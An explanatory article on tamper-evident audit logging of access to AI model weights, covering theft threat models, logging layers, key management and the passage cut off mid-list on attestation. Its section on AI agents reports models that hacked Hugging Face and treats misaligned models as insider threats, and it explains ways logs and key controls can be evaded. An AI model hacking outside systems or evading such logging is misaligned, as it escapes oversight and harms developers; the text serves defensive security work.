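# Tamper-evident audit logging of access to AI model weights

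## Model weights, their copies, and what an access log is for

An audit log records what users and programs did on a computer system, and when. A tamper-evident log also lets a later reader detect that someone altered or removed entries. Companies that train advanced AI models have a particular use for such a log because their most valuable asset is a file containing the model's weights, and anyone who copies it has, for most purposes, the model. A developer that suspects a theft needs a record of every read, copy and decryption of that file, and grounds for believing that the thief did not edit the record.

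### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, calls them "massive matrices". Running a model consists largely of multiplying these matrices by numbers that represent the user's text. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB) of storage. RAND (2024), in a study of weight security, puts leading models in the terabyte range and expects them to grow.

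Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all of the cost of the model, because most of that cost is training. In 2024 figures quoted by RAND, training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, which an attacker might infer from the weights themselves. The developer's usage monitoring does not cover the stolen copy, and Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the safety training.

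Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact and the model running as usual, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft. Unless the thief uses or publishes the copy in a way that someone recognises, the main evidence is whatever the computers recorded during the copying. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The public learned of those leaks because the files appeared online, but an intelligence service that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself.

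### Where the copies are

A developer always has more than one copy of a model's weights. During training it saves copies at intervals, called checkpoints, so that it does not lose the whole run if hardware fails. Some checkpoints stay on disk long afterwards. The finished weights go into central storage, and from there to the machines that serve users, which hold them in memory in usable form. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. There are also backups, and copies that researchers make for a week's experiment and forget, which later turn out to be the easiest for a thief to steal. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data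 centres.

This section and later ones use the example of a developer that has split a 2 TB weight file into 2,000 pieces of 1 GB each. The developer runs 500 serving groups, each a set of machines that together hold one working copy of the model. Each group loads the whole file once a day, so there are 500 whole-file loads and 1,000,000 piece reads a day, all of them legitimate.

RAND expects the large size of the weight file to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Moving the 2 TB takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 44 hours if a cautious thief limits the rate to 100 megabits per second. Other secrets are far smaller. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and Thiergart points out that a valuable algorithmic idea may amount to a couple of lines of code. A log of file reads will not record the theft of either. It will also not record distillation,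 in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers to ordinary queries, because the rival never accesses the weight file.

### Why developers cannot rely on prevention alone

RAND sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers each can likely stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. SL5 addresses the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND requires only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of them. Every level includes some form of access log.

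In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and thought that no off-the-shelf solution could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, still treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Thiergart's informal impression in May 2025, now well over a year old, was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

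The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some facts support the pessimists. State attackers collect zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outsider finding it. Disconnecting a network from the internet may not fully isolate it. One interviewee said that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that are supposed to have no link to the internet. Weights in daily use also have to remain accessible. In the example above, machines have to open the file 500 times a day, and an intruder needs only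 to look like one of those machines.

Insiders are a separate difficulty because they already have access. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes the arrest, announced in October 2026, of an OpenAI engineer whom US authorities charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the company also told the newspaper that, since before ChatGPT, there had been internal warnings that outsiders could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The charge is an allegation and concerns conversations rather than weights. It is relevant to weights only because an employee with legitimate access can get past most of the barriers that a developer builds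 against outsiders.

A developer has to plan for the aftermath of a possible theft, when others will also want answers from it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business judgement. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, describes letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked five companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights illegally. A company can answer that request only as well as its records allow. Alper's report notes that few thefts of weights are known, but this is weak reassurance, since many of RAND's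 national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Ordinary access logs may be of little use against a skilled attacker. RAND warns that an attacker with a large stock of zero-days can defeat monitoring software along with the other defences. An attacker who can reach the weights can probably also reach a log stored on the same machines.

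### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-evident log is one in which alteration will show. This is a more modest claim than tamper-proof, which would mean that nobody could alter the log. No engineer can promise that for a record on a machine that an intruder may control or that somebody may have physical access to. The foil seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident because it doesn't prevent anyone from opening the bottle, but it lets the next person see that somebody did. The seal is useful only if the next person looks and the intruder cannot replace it. Detection also doesn't restore what was deleted, so if an intruder wipes the whole log, the developer knows that something happened but has lost the entries that would have shown what.

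Three cryptographic tools can make tampering with a log detectable. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public function computes from any data, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that software computes from a message and a secret key, so only holders of the key can make or check it. A digital signature is a tag that its maker computes with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

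Hashes, MACs and signatures protect a log entry such as "03:10, group 212, piece 0417, read" in different ways. If the log stores only a hash beside the entry, an intruder can change 212 to 221 and compute a new hash, since the hash function is public. The hash helps only if a copy of it is kept somewhere the intruder cannot write. To forge a MAC, the intruder needs the secret key, but the logging machine needs that key too, so an intruder who has taken over the machine may already have it. Signatures have the same weakness, since the machine must hold the signing key, but an outside auditor can verify every entry with the public key, which cannot be used to forge one.

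Signatures can also become insecure over time. Many now in use rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. thezvi reports in the newsletter *AI #197* that the US government and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such computers. The threat matters more for a log than for a web connection that lasts seconds, because an investigator may need to rely on a log entry years after it was signed.

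### Coverage, integrity and interpretation

Anyone relying on an access log needs to know whether every access produced a record (coverage), whether each record is unchanged since the system wrote it (integrity), and what an accurate record means (interpretation). Cryptography mainly helps with integrity, and a log that is perfect in one of these respects can still be worthless if it fails in another.

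Suppose the developer in the example keeps the main copy of the file, a backup, and a copy on a research cluster. It signs every entry in the main copy's access log, and outside parties vouch for the log as a whole. If a thief copies the backup, the investigator can verify all of that day's million entries, but none of them will relate to the theft.

The developer now logs access to all three copies, but it writes the entries to a plain text file on a server where the next thief has administrator rights. The system records the theft in 2,000 lines, one for each piece, and the thief deletes them. Although the log covered every copy, the investigator again finds no record of the theft.

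Even a complete and intact log may not reveal a theft. Suppose a thief with an engineer's stolen credentials starts an extra load on serving group 212 at 03:10 and copies the pieces as they arrive. The log shows 501 loads that day instead of the expected 500, and 1,002,000 piece reads, an increase of 0.2 per cent. Every entry is accurate, but serving machines routinely crash and reload, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the extra load was a restart or the theft of the model.

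Coverage is the share of possible routes to the weights on which an access produces a record. It is easy to mistake for the chance of recording a thief, but a developer that logs two copies out of three does not have a two-in-three chance, because a thief who knows the system will take the third. Gaps matter more for showing that nobody took the weights, which is the finding a worried developer most wants, than for showing that someone may have. The first requires a log with no relevant gaps and no missing entries, while a genuine entry that shows a suspicious read is evidence even if the log is patchy elsewhere.

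### The path of one entry

In a complete system, more than one component records a single read. When group 212 restarts, it requests piece 0417 from the storage system. The storage system, or the operating system beneath it, logs the account, machine, piece, time and number of bytes. The piece arrives encrypted, so the group also sends a request to a key management service (KMS), which holds the keys and decides request by request whether to use or release them. The KMS writes its own record, which an investigator can later compare with the storage system's.

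A logging service then links the entry to the previous one by including that one's hash, and sends it to write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions for a set period. Periodically, the service builds a Merkle tree from the whole log, a tree of hashes whose top hash depends on every entry, and signs the top hash. An independent witness checks that the log has only been added to since the last check, then countersigns. Protective hardware can shield the signing key and logging code from administrators of the machine they run on.

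Reviewers compare the day's loads with the restarts and software releases that should explain them, and a custody account lists which copies should exist and where. If someone becomes suspicious months later, an investigator retrieves the entry for piece 0417, obtains a proof that the entry was already in the log that night, and checks the witness's countersignature. The investigator then knows that group 212 read one gigabyte at 03:10, but still has to find out why.

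## Recording reads and copies of weight files

When serving group 212 reads piece 0417, the request passes through several layers of software, and the developer can record the read at any of them. Different facts about the read are available at each layer, and at each one somebody can turn the recording off.

### Where a developer can record a read

Developers often keep large files in an object store, a service that holds files as named objects and sends them over the network on request. The store can record which account requested each object, from what network address, and when. But CloudTrail, a logging service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), does not record reads of individual objects by default, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. The customer has to turn on "data events" and pay extra for them. A developer that never did so could find out who had created or reconfigured its storage,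 but not who had downloaded the weights from it.

Even with data events on, the log may miss some reads of the weights, because the customer chooses which types of storage to log. AWS lists ordinary stored objects, objects in its faster "directory buckets" and blocks read from disk snapshots as separate types. If an engineer takes a snapshot of a disk that holds the weights, a log set up only for ordinary objects will not include reads of the snapshot. Support also varies by region and date. In July 2025 the China edition of AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* stated that CloudTrail could not log object reads in directory buckets, while the current global documentation lists them as supported.

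An administrator with permission to edit the CloudTrail settings can limit what CloudTrail records. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a guide to logging storage that holds sensitive data, instructs the administrator to select individual buckets (named containers for objects) and choose read events, write events or both. CloudTrail can also filter by the requester's identity, so an intruder with permission to edit the settings could exclude one stolen account and leave the rest of the log looking normal. CloudTrail normally records changes to its settings, so an attentive reviewer might notice the edit.

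A storage gateway is a server that the developer puts between the store and the machines that request pieces of the weight files. Because the developer controls the gateway's software, the gateway can require information that a cloud store doesn't, such as the job and the approval, and refuse requests that lack it. The gateway doesn't record reads by someone who uses credentials for the store to connect to the store directly. Anyone who can install new gateway software can turn off its recording.

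On a training cluster, the weights may instead sit in a shared file system, where many machines can open them as ordinary files. The file system's servers can log which machine opened which file. Many file systems also record when each file was last read, but each new read overwrites that time, and administrators often disable the feature to save disk writes. Machines also keep recently read data in their own memory, so a second program on the same machine can read it without a new request to the server. The file system's administrators control its log, and anyone with direct access to the underlying disks can read the weights without appearing in it.

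To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux can record each such request with the program and user account behind it, even for a forgotten local copy that no storage server handles. The record does not include how much of the file the program read. Recording every read request doesn't fully solve this, because a program can map a file into its memory and then read it without further requests. The kernel may also drop records when it is busy. Anyone with administrator rights can ordinarily change the rules that determine what is recorded. Linux can lock these rules until the next restart, but an intruder who controls the kernel can bypass the lock.

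A job scheduler assigns a cluster's machines to pieces of work. It records who submitted a job, which machines it ran on, and when it started and stopped, but not which files it opened. These records mainly help explain reads that another layer recorded. For example, if the scheduler restarted group 212 at 03:09, the restart is an innocent explanation for the load at 03:10. The scheduler does not record engineers who log in to a machine directly, and the cluster's administrators can turn off its logging.

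Developers can also add logging to the program that uses the weights. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) wrote a small Python library for this, which they describe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. An engineer adds a couple of lines to a training script, which then logs an event whenever it saves a checkpoint. A script without those lines leaves no record, so the method helps colleagues who want to document a model's history, but a thief can still copy the weights without being recorded.

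### A link with no record behind it

A log of reads can also miss when someone creates a new way to access the files. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how this happened at Microsoft. In July 2020, a Microsoft research team published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link to download them from Azure cloud storage. The link gave access to the entire storage account, which also held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also overwrite or delete the files.

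The link contained a shared access signature (SAS), a token that Azure storage accepts in place of a login. The team used a type of token that a user's browser creates by fetching the storage account's secret key and signing the permissions and expiry date locally. Azure takes no part in the signing, so it had no record of the token, and the account still looked private to anyone who inspected it. Administrators could not list the tokens in circulation, and they could cancel one only by replacing the account key, which cancelled every other token signed with it. The team's first token ran until 5 October 2021, and the next day someone extended it to 2051.

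Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The link had been public for almost three years. Wiz sells tools that search for such tokens, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as dangerous, but Microsoft confirmed the central facts. The Record quotes Microsoft's explanation that an employee had shared an overly permissive token for an internal storage account. Fortune (2023) reported Microsoft's statement that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

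Azure would have treated a read by a stranger who used the link as authorised. The read would have left a detailed record only if someone had already turned on logging for that storage account. In 2023 customers had to do this one account at a time, at a cost that rose with the number of requests. The log would have shown the token's permissions and which key signed it, but a link does not identify the person who uses it. A token would also not appear in the log until someone used it, so a developer protecting weights needs a record of each grant of access as well as each read. For temporary sharing, Wiz recommended a different type of token, which Azure ties to the identity of the user who made it and which expires within seven days.

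### What one record should contain

An account name, an object name and a time are not enough to investigate the extra load on group 212. Ojewale and colleagues propose that every event include an identifier, a time, the system and actor involved, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment it concerns. They also add the code version to training events and record approvals as separate events that include the approver's reasons. Their format is meant for reconstructing a model's history. It has no dedicated field for the range of bytes read or their destination, both of which matter in a theft, but it has a free-form field that could hold them.

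A fuller record of group 212's read, written by a storage gateway, might look like this:

| Field | Sample value | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 03:10:14 UTC | Its own clock |
| Person or service | Serving group 212, machine 3 | The credential that came with the request |
| Job | Restart job 88213 | The job scheduler |
| Code version | Serving software, build 5f2c | The requester's claim, unless hardware confirms it |
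| File and hash | Main weights, piece 0417, hash beginning 9ab4 | A list of hashes made when the developer saved the file |
| Byte range | 0 to 999,999,999 (the whole piece) | Its own count of bytes sent |
| Destination | Network address of machine 3 | The network connection |
| Approval | Standing approval 118, routine serving loads | The developer's approval system |

The right-hand column matters because an intruder can lie about some of these facts more easily than others. The gateway counts the bytes itself, but it may have to rely on the requester to report the code version. It can also trace the bytes only as far as machine 3, which may pass them on.

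The hash identifies a piece by its content, so it still matches if someone renames the file, but not if they compress the piece or change a single number in it. The byte range shows whether a program read only the first few thousand bytes of a piece to learn its format or read the whole gigabyte.

Routine loads can share a standing approval, but anything unusual needs its own. Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights, including at least one custodian with the highest internal clearance. The record of such an operation should name both people.

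Developers let outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. A few of those tests require access to the model's internals, so some people who read the weights will not be employees. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, gives read access to a model's internals an indicative rating of high risk for theft. Its recommendations include limiting access to the agreed evaluation, logging and reviewing sessions, and making credentials expire automatically. The log entry for an evaluator's read therefore needs the name of the outside organisation, the evaluation that justified the read and the date on which permission ends.

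### How many records, and how a copy differs from a load

At 500 bytes each, the example's 1,000,000 piece reads a day produce 0.5 GB of records, or about 183 GB a year. Ten years of records would take less space than one copy of the weights. The average rate is about 12 records a second. If a software release made all 500 groups reload within ten minutes, the rate would rise to about 1,700 a second, which is still not demanding for a logging service. Volume becomes a problem if the developer records in much finer detail. If programs read the pieces 1 megabyte at a time and the kernel records every request, the log grows by a billion records, or 500 GB, a day.

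Telling a copy from a load is harder, because both can begin with the same 2,000 reads. A routine load follows a restart or a software release, and when it finishes, the group starts answering users. A copy puts the bytes somewhere new, so it should also produce a large file on another disk or a large flow of data out of the machine. The developer has to log writes and outgoing traffic as well as reads to detect it. If the thief on group 212 forwards the pieces slowly, the network records will show many hours of steady traffic from a machine that normally sends out text.

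Some copies do not involve an ordinary read. In Amazon S3, for example, a CopyObject call can duplicate an object without sending its bytes to the requester. A log that keeps only GetObject events, the usual record of a download, will not include that call.

Someone can also copy a weight file gradually. An engineer investigating a crash may have good reason to read 20 pieces, but one who reads 20 new pieces a day has the whole file after 100 days, even though no single day's reads look alarming. The developer can notice the pattern only by counting the distinct pieces that each person or service has read over several months, so the records must include the piece and the byte range.

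### One unavoidable path

Adding capture points leaves fewer unrecorded routes but does not prove that none remain. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have used a stricter idea called the reference monitor. This is a component that checks every access, that users cannot bypass or alter, and that is small enough to examine thoroughly. For weights, the developer could give object store credentials only to the gateway, block every other connection to the store, and allow no copies elsewhere.

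Having a single path to the weights lets an auditor test whether the log covers every read. Otherwise, the auditor would have to find every route to the weights and might overlook the same one the developer forgot. The auditor can try to read a piece of the weights directly from a laptop and from a serving machine, and confirm that both attempts fail. The auditor can also send a known number of reads through the gateway and count the records. If the store keeps its own log, any read that appears there but not in the gateway's log bypassed the gateway.

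Comparing totals also helps, but the totals must be precise. The example's 500 loads move 1,000 TB a day, and one stolen copy adds only 2 TB. The addressing information on network packets can add more than that to the traffic, so an auditor relying on a simple network meter could easily miss the theft. The auditor has to compare the bytes of file data that the store sent with the bytes that the gateway recorded.

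A flow of 1,000 TB a day averages about 93 gigabits per second, so the gateway has to be a fleet of machines, and if they all fail, no serving group can reload. Developers can reduce the load with caches, which are temporary copies closer to the serving machines, but a cache is another route to the weights unless it enforces and records the same checks. In a table of controls for deployed models, RAND recommends a central inventory of production models and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. A developer needs both before it can claim to have a single path to the weights. RAND also recommends regular backups, and because each backup is another route to the weights, it has to be stored behind the gateway too.

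The gateway's control ends once it has delivered the weights to a machine, so the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues restricts the machines themselves. It puts every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network within one building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and engineers may not write and run code interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth forces larger transfers onto encrypted drives, so the developer has fewer exits to record. This first version covers measures that take years to prepare and has no section on audit logs. An attack could also produce a log made up entirely of accurate, approved entries because, according to the standard, current AI chips cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract data.

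### AI agents as accessors

More and more of the requests inside an AI company come from AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running programs and opening files. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, a Reuters report of September 2026, cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. The figure does not show how many of them accessed weights. If one in a hundred loaded the example's weights once a day, the log would gain 300 loads and 600,000 piece reads a day, and a single stolen load would be harder to pick out.

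People cannot follow that much activity. In August, Anthropic's software screened more than a billion agent decisions before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to humans. Software will therefore do most of the reading of any access log that covers agents, and it needs entries that distinguish one agent from another.

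If all the agents on a platform share one service account, the log will contain only that account's name. A useful entry would identify the run, its model version, the task, and the person responsible: "agent run 58120, model version 7, task 3391 (compare two checkpoints), started by agent run 58044, responsible employee 2207". The platform should issue each run a separate credential that expires when the task ends, so that the identity in the log does not depend on what the agent writes about itself. When an agent starts another agent, the platform should record the same responsible employee for the new run, and the gateway should refuse any request that cannot be traced to a responsible employee. That employee should have approved the task and be able to stop it.

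Agents may also be the intruders. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insider threats, and their design confines AI-run experiments to machines outside the Weight Enclaves. An agent's stated reason for reading a weight file may be worth recording, but only as an unverified claim.

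A developer that screens an agent's actions still needs to log the agent's reads, because a single approved action, such as running a script, may involve reading all 2,000 pieces. If the developer puts the same task number in the screening record and in the gateway's entries, an investigator can trace those reads back to the decision that allowed them.

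## Tying decryption to a logged key release

A storage gateway records only the reads that go through it, and a thief may find a forgotten backup that no gateway protects. If the developer has encrypted every copy of the weights, the thief still needs a key to use that backup. The developer can keep the key in one well-guarded place and log every request for it, so that opening any copy requires a logged request. Encryption also makes theft harder, which is why RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists it among its controls for deployed weights.

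### Envelope encryption

A KMS handles short secrets such as keys, and a developer could not practically send it a 2 TB file to decrypt 500 times a day. Developers instead use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in the KMS, often inside a hardware security module, a hardened device that can use a key without revealing it.

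The developer prepares the file once:

1. Its software requests a new data key from the KMS, which returns a readable version and a "wrapped" version, meaning one encrypted with the master key.
2. The software encrypts the weights with the readable data key, erases that key, and stores the wrapped one beside the encrypted file.

A serving group then takes these steps at each load:

1. It downloads the encrypted weights and sends the wrapped data key to the KMS.
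2. The KMS checks that the group has permission, unwraps the data key with the master key, records the request and returns the readable key.
3. The group decrypts the weights in memory and erases the data key.

AWS protects CloudTrail's own log files in this way. According to AWS's *How Amazon CloudTrail uses Amazon KMS*, the storage service removes the readable data key from memory as soon as possible after use, and each decryption request leaves an entry in the customer's log. The sample entry in *GenerateDataKey* includes the requester's identity, the time and the network address. A requester can also attach an "encryption context", a label that might contain the file name and piece number. The KMS later unwraps the key only if the requester supplies the same label, so a thief cannot open piece 0417 under the name of a harmless file. Failed attempts also leave entries, such as the example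 in *Decrypt* of a user who named the wrong master key.

### What a thief with the encrypted file still needs

Suppose a thief copies an encrypted backup together with its wrapped data key. A 256-bit data key has about 10^77 possible values, and a computer making a billion billion guesses a second would need roughly 10^51 years to try them all. The thief's practical option is to get the KMS to unwrap the key, and that request creates a record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running AI models in protected hardware, describes this as a change in what decryption requires. Knowing the key no longer matters, and the requester needs permission under the KMS's policy instead. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now calls itself Irregular.)

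The argument fails if a readable copy of the weights exists anywhere. Ordinary training produces unencrypted weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready. The argument also fails if a program kept the data key after an earlier, legitimate load, because that key can decrypt every copy encrypted with it without another request. Replacing the master key does not help, since the data key stays the same. The developer has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete the old copies, but the old key still opens any copy that the thief already has. A thief can also take the weights from a machine's memory after a legitimate release, without needing a key.

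Where decryption happens also matters. With server-side encryption in Amazon S3, the storage service obtains the data key itself and sends decrypted weights to anyone with the right permissions. The KMS still records the request, but a thief with those permissions gets an unencrypted file. If the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, a thief who downloads them gets only ciphertext and has to make a separate request to the KMS to decrypt them.

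### Recording the request before releasing the key

If a KMS releases a key before writing the log entry, a crash between the two steps leaves a release with no record. An intruder who can interrupt the connection to the log may be able to cause the same gap on purpose. AWS KMS does not wait for CloudTrail to deliver a log file before it answers a request. AWS warns that CloudTrail cannot deliver logs if someone disables the key that encrypts them or misconfigures that key's policy.

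A stricter design makes the log entry a condition of the release:

1. Group 212 sends the KMS its wrapped data key, its credentials, the reason for the load and a random number that it has never used before.
2. The KMS checks the group's permission and writes an entry that includes a hash of the whole request.
3. A separate log service saves the entry on several disks and returns a signed receipt, which contains the entry's hash, its position in the log and the time.
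4. The KMS checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the request. Only then does it unwrap the data key and send it to the group.
5. The KMS adds a second entry to confirm that it sent the key.

The random number makes every request's hash different, so nobody can reuse an old receipt for a new request. If the KMS crashes between the third and fourth steps, the log contains a request that never led to a release, but the missing confirmation helps an investigator recognise the false alarm. If the KMS logged the request only after releasing the key, a crash could leave a release unrecorded, which is far worse for a developer trying to show that nobody opened the weights.

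The receipt does not protect against someone who controls the KMS, because that person can change the software to skip the check. One defence is to run the KMS in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that does this for encrypted user data. Its operators publish the KMS's software and access policies in a public log, so outsiders can check which code controls access to the keys. To obtain the key for a final result, the processing system must send the KMS an update to its stored state. This is a working precedent for making a key depend on a write, although the update is not an audit entry with a signed receipt.

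### When the log is down

If the KMS requires a receipt, nobody can load the weights while the log is unavailable. Serving groups that are already running keep the weights in memory and continue to handle requests. In the running example, a load starts about every three minutes, so an hour's outage would delay about 21 loads. The outage would be much more serious if a power failure had also stopped all 500 groups.

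The developer can make an outage less likely by running five log servers and treating an entry as saved once three have stored it. The log then survives the loss of any two servers, and each saved entry is still on at least one of the other three. The log also needs to get its own encryption key from somewhere other than the KMS. Otherwise, after a complete shutdown, the log service could not start without a key from the KMS, and the KMS could not release that key without a receipt from the log.

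Some developers may prefer to keep releasing keys during an outage and save the log entries for later, but a thief would then only have to disable the log before requesting the key. A safer emergency procedure would give two custodians a sealed offline copy of the key, require a written record of its use, and have the developer re-encrypt the weights afterwards.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer keep the KMS offline by default and connect it only when the inference service needs to decrypt the weights. This would work better for a model with few users than for one that the developer loads 500 times a day.

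### Keypad

*Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011) measures how logged key requests affect performance in a file system from the University of Washington. The system is designed to let the owner of a lost laptop or USB stick find out which files someone has opened since the loss. Ordinary disk encryption cannot do this, because a thief who finds the password on a sticky note can read everything without the owner knowing.

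Keypad encrypts each file with its own data key and wraps that key with a second one, which it keeps on a remote server. To open a file, the laptop sends the server the file's random identifier. The server saves the identifier and the time in its log before it returns the wrapping key. A thief who removes the disk and reads it with other equipment still has to request this key to decrypt the files. Once the owner reports the loss, the server can refuse all further requests, even for files on a USB stick with no network connection of its own.

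Investigators can learn little from a file's identifier, so a second server stores the files' names. A thief could exploit this by blocking the laptop's last update and registering a tax return under the name of a harmless download. Keypad prevents this with identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. When a user renames a file, Keypad encrypts the file's data key using the new name as the public key. Unlocking the file then requires submitting its true name to the server to get the matching private key.

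Requesting a key for every read would make the laptop very slow on a poor connection, so Keypad keeps keys in memory for a short time. The researchers tested this by compiling the Apache web server, which involved 75,744 reads and writes. With keys cached for 100 seconds, only 486 of these required contacting the key server. Over a simulated 3G connection, the compilation took 79.4 minutes with a one-second cache and 9.2 minutes with a 100-second cache. Keypad can also fetch the keys for a whole directory after several requests for files in it. With both techniques, it was 2.8 per cent slower on an office network than the same encrypted file system without auditing. On 3G it was 2.7 times slower, even with its other optimisations.

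Caching makes the log less precise, because a thief can extract any keys in memory at the time of the theft and use them without a new request. If an owner last had the laptop at 19:00 and keys are cached for 100 seconds, the owner must treat every file with a log entry since 18:58:20 as exposed. Traces from one researcher's 12-day trial of Keypad implied an average of 38 keys in memory at any moment. Fetching keys for whole directories also produced some false alarms. In three simulated thefts, the log listed 30, 67 and 12 files, including 3, 6 and 0 that the thief had not opened. The owner could be confident that the thief had not opened any file that was not on the list.

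Geambasu and colleagues argue that owners of highly sensitive data would rather lose access temporarily than risk an unrecorded disclosure. That is more plausible for a tax return than for a public AI service, where an outage affects every user. They also assume that the audit servers are secure, and they exclude malware and thieves who tamper with a device and return it unnoticed. An intruder in an AI developer's network is likely to be working inside a running machine, so there is no moment of loss to mark where an audit should begin. Keypad is good evidence that recording before release is practical, but its guarantee about files missing from the log does not hold against that intruder.

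### How many reads one record covers

The developer in the running example can choose how much of the weight file each key opens. Using more keys, each for a smaller part of the file, makes the log more detailed and limits what a thief can decrypt with any one key.

| Arrangement | Key records a day | What one saved key opens |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the file, with a single request a day shared by all groups | 1 | 2 TB |
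| One key for the file, requested at each load | 500 | 2 TB |
| One key for every 100 pieces | 10,000 | 100 GB |
| One key for every piece | 1,000,000 | 1 GB |

If each piece of the file has its own key, an engineer who needs 20 pieces to investigate a crash gets 20 keys, and the log identifies each piece. A single key for the whole file would let the engineer decrypt all 2,000 pieces, and the key log could not show how many were decrypted. Using separate keys adds a modest delay. If each key request took 5 milliseconds, 2,000 requests made one after another would add 10 seconds to a load.

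Caching a key can prevent the creation of a record that an investigator needs. If group 212 requests a key at each load, the extra load at 03:10 adds a record to the key log. But if the group caches the key for 24 hours, it can load the file again at 03:10 without contacting the KMS, and the key log for that day looks normal.

AWS customers can turn on a form of caching called S3 Bucket Keys with a few clicks. S3 then obtains a short-lived key for the whole bucket and uses it for many requests, instead of calling the KMS each time someone requests an encrypted object. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* puts the saving in KMS request costs at up to 99 per cent. If requests also fell by 99 per cent, the example's 1,000,000 key records a day would become 10,000.

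Turning on Bucket Keys also makes KMS log entries list the bucket instead of the object, so they no longer show which piece someone opened. In addition, S3 does not recheck the KMS key policy for later requests that use the cached key. If the developer withdraws a group's permission to use the master key, the group may be able to keep reading until the cached key expires, unless the developer also withdraws its permission to read the bucket.

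S3 fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester, so the AWS KMS log has at least one entry for each. But S3 distinguishes requesters by their account, role and permissions. If all 500 serving groups use one role with the same permissions, they count as one requester. A separate role for each group would at least put every group in the log.

The storage log can still record each read of a piece if the developer has turned on data events, but the KMS log no longer provides an independent check on it. For weight files, the saving hardly justifies losing that check, since the example's million requests cost $3 a day at $0.03 per 10,000. An auditor should check the setting on individual objects as well as on the bucket, because whoever uploads an object can override the bucket's setting.

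### Releasing keys only to approved software

A key record identifies the credentials behind a request, and a thief may have stolen them. The KMS can also require remote attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which device it is and what software it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out how this works for encrypted weights. The program that loads the model runs in an enclave, meaning a TEE isolated from everything else on the machine:

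1. The hardware computes hashes of the enclave's software, called measurements, as it starts.
2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and the temporary public key.
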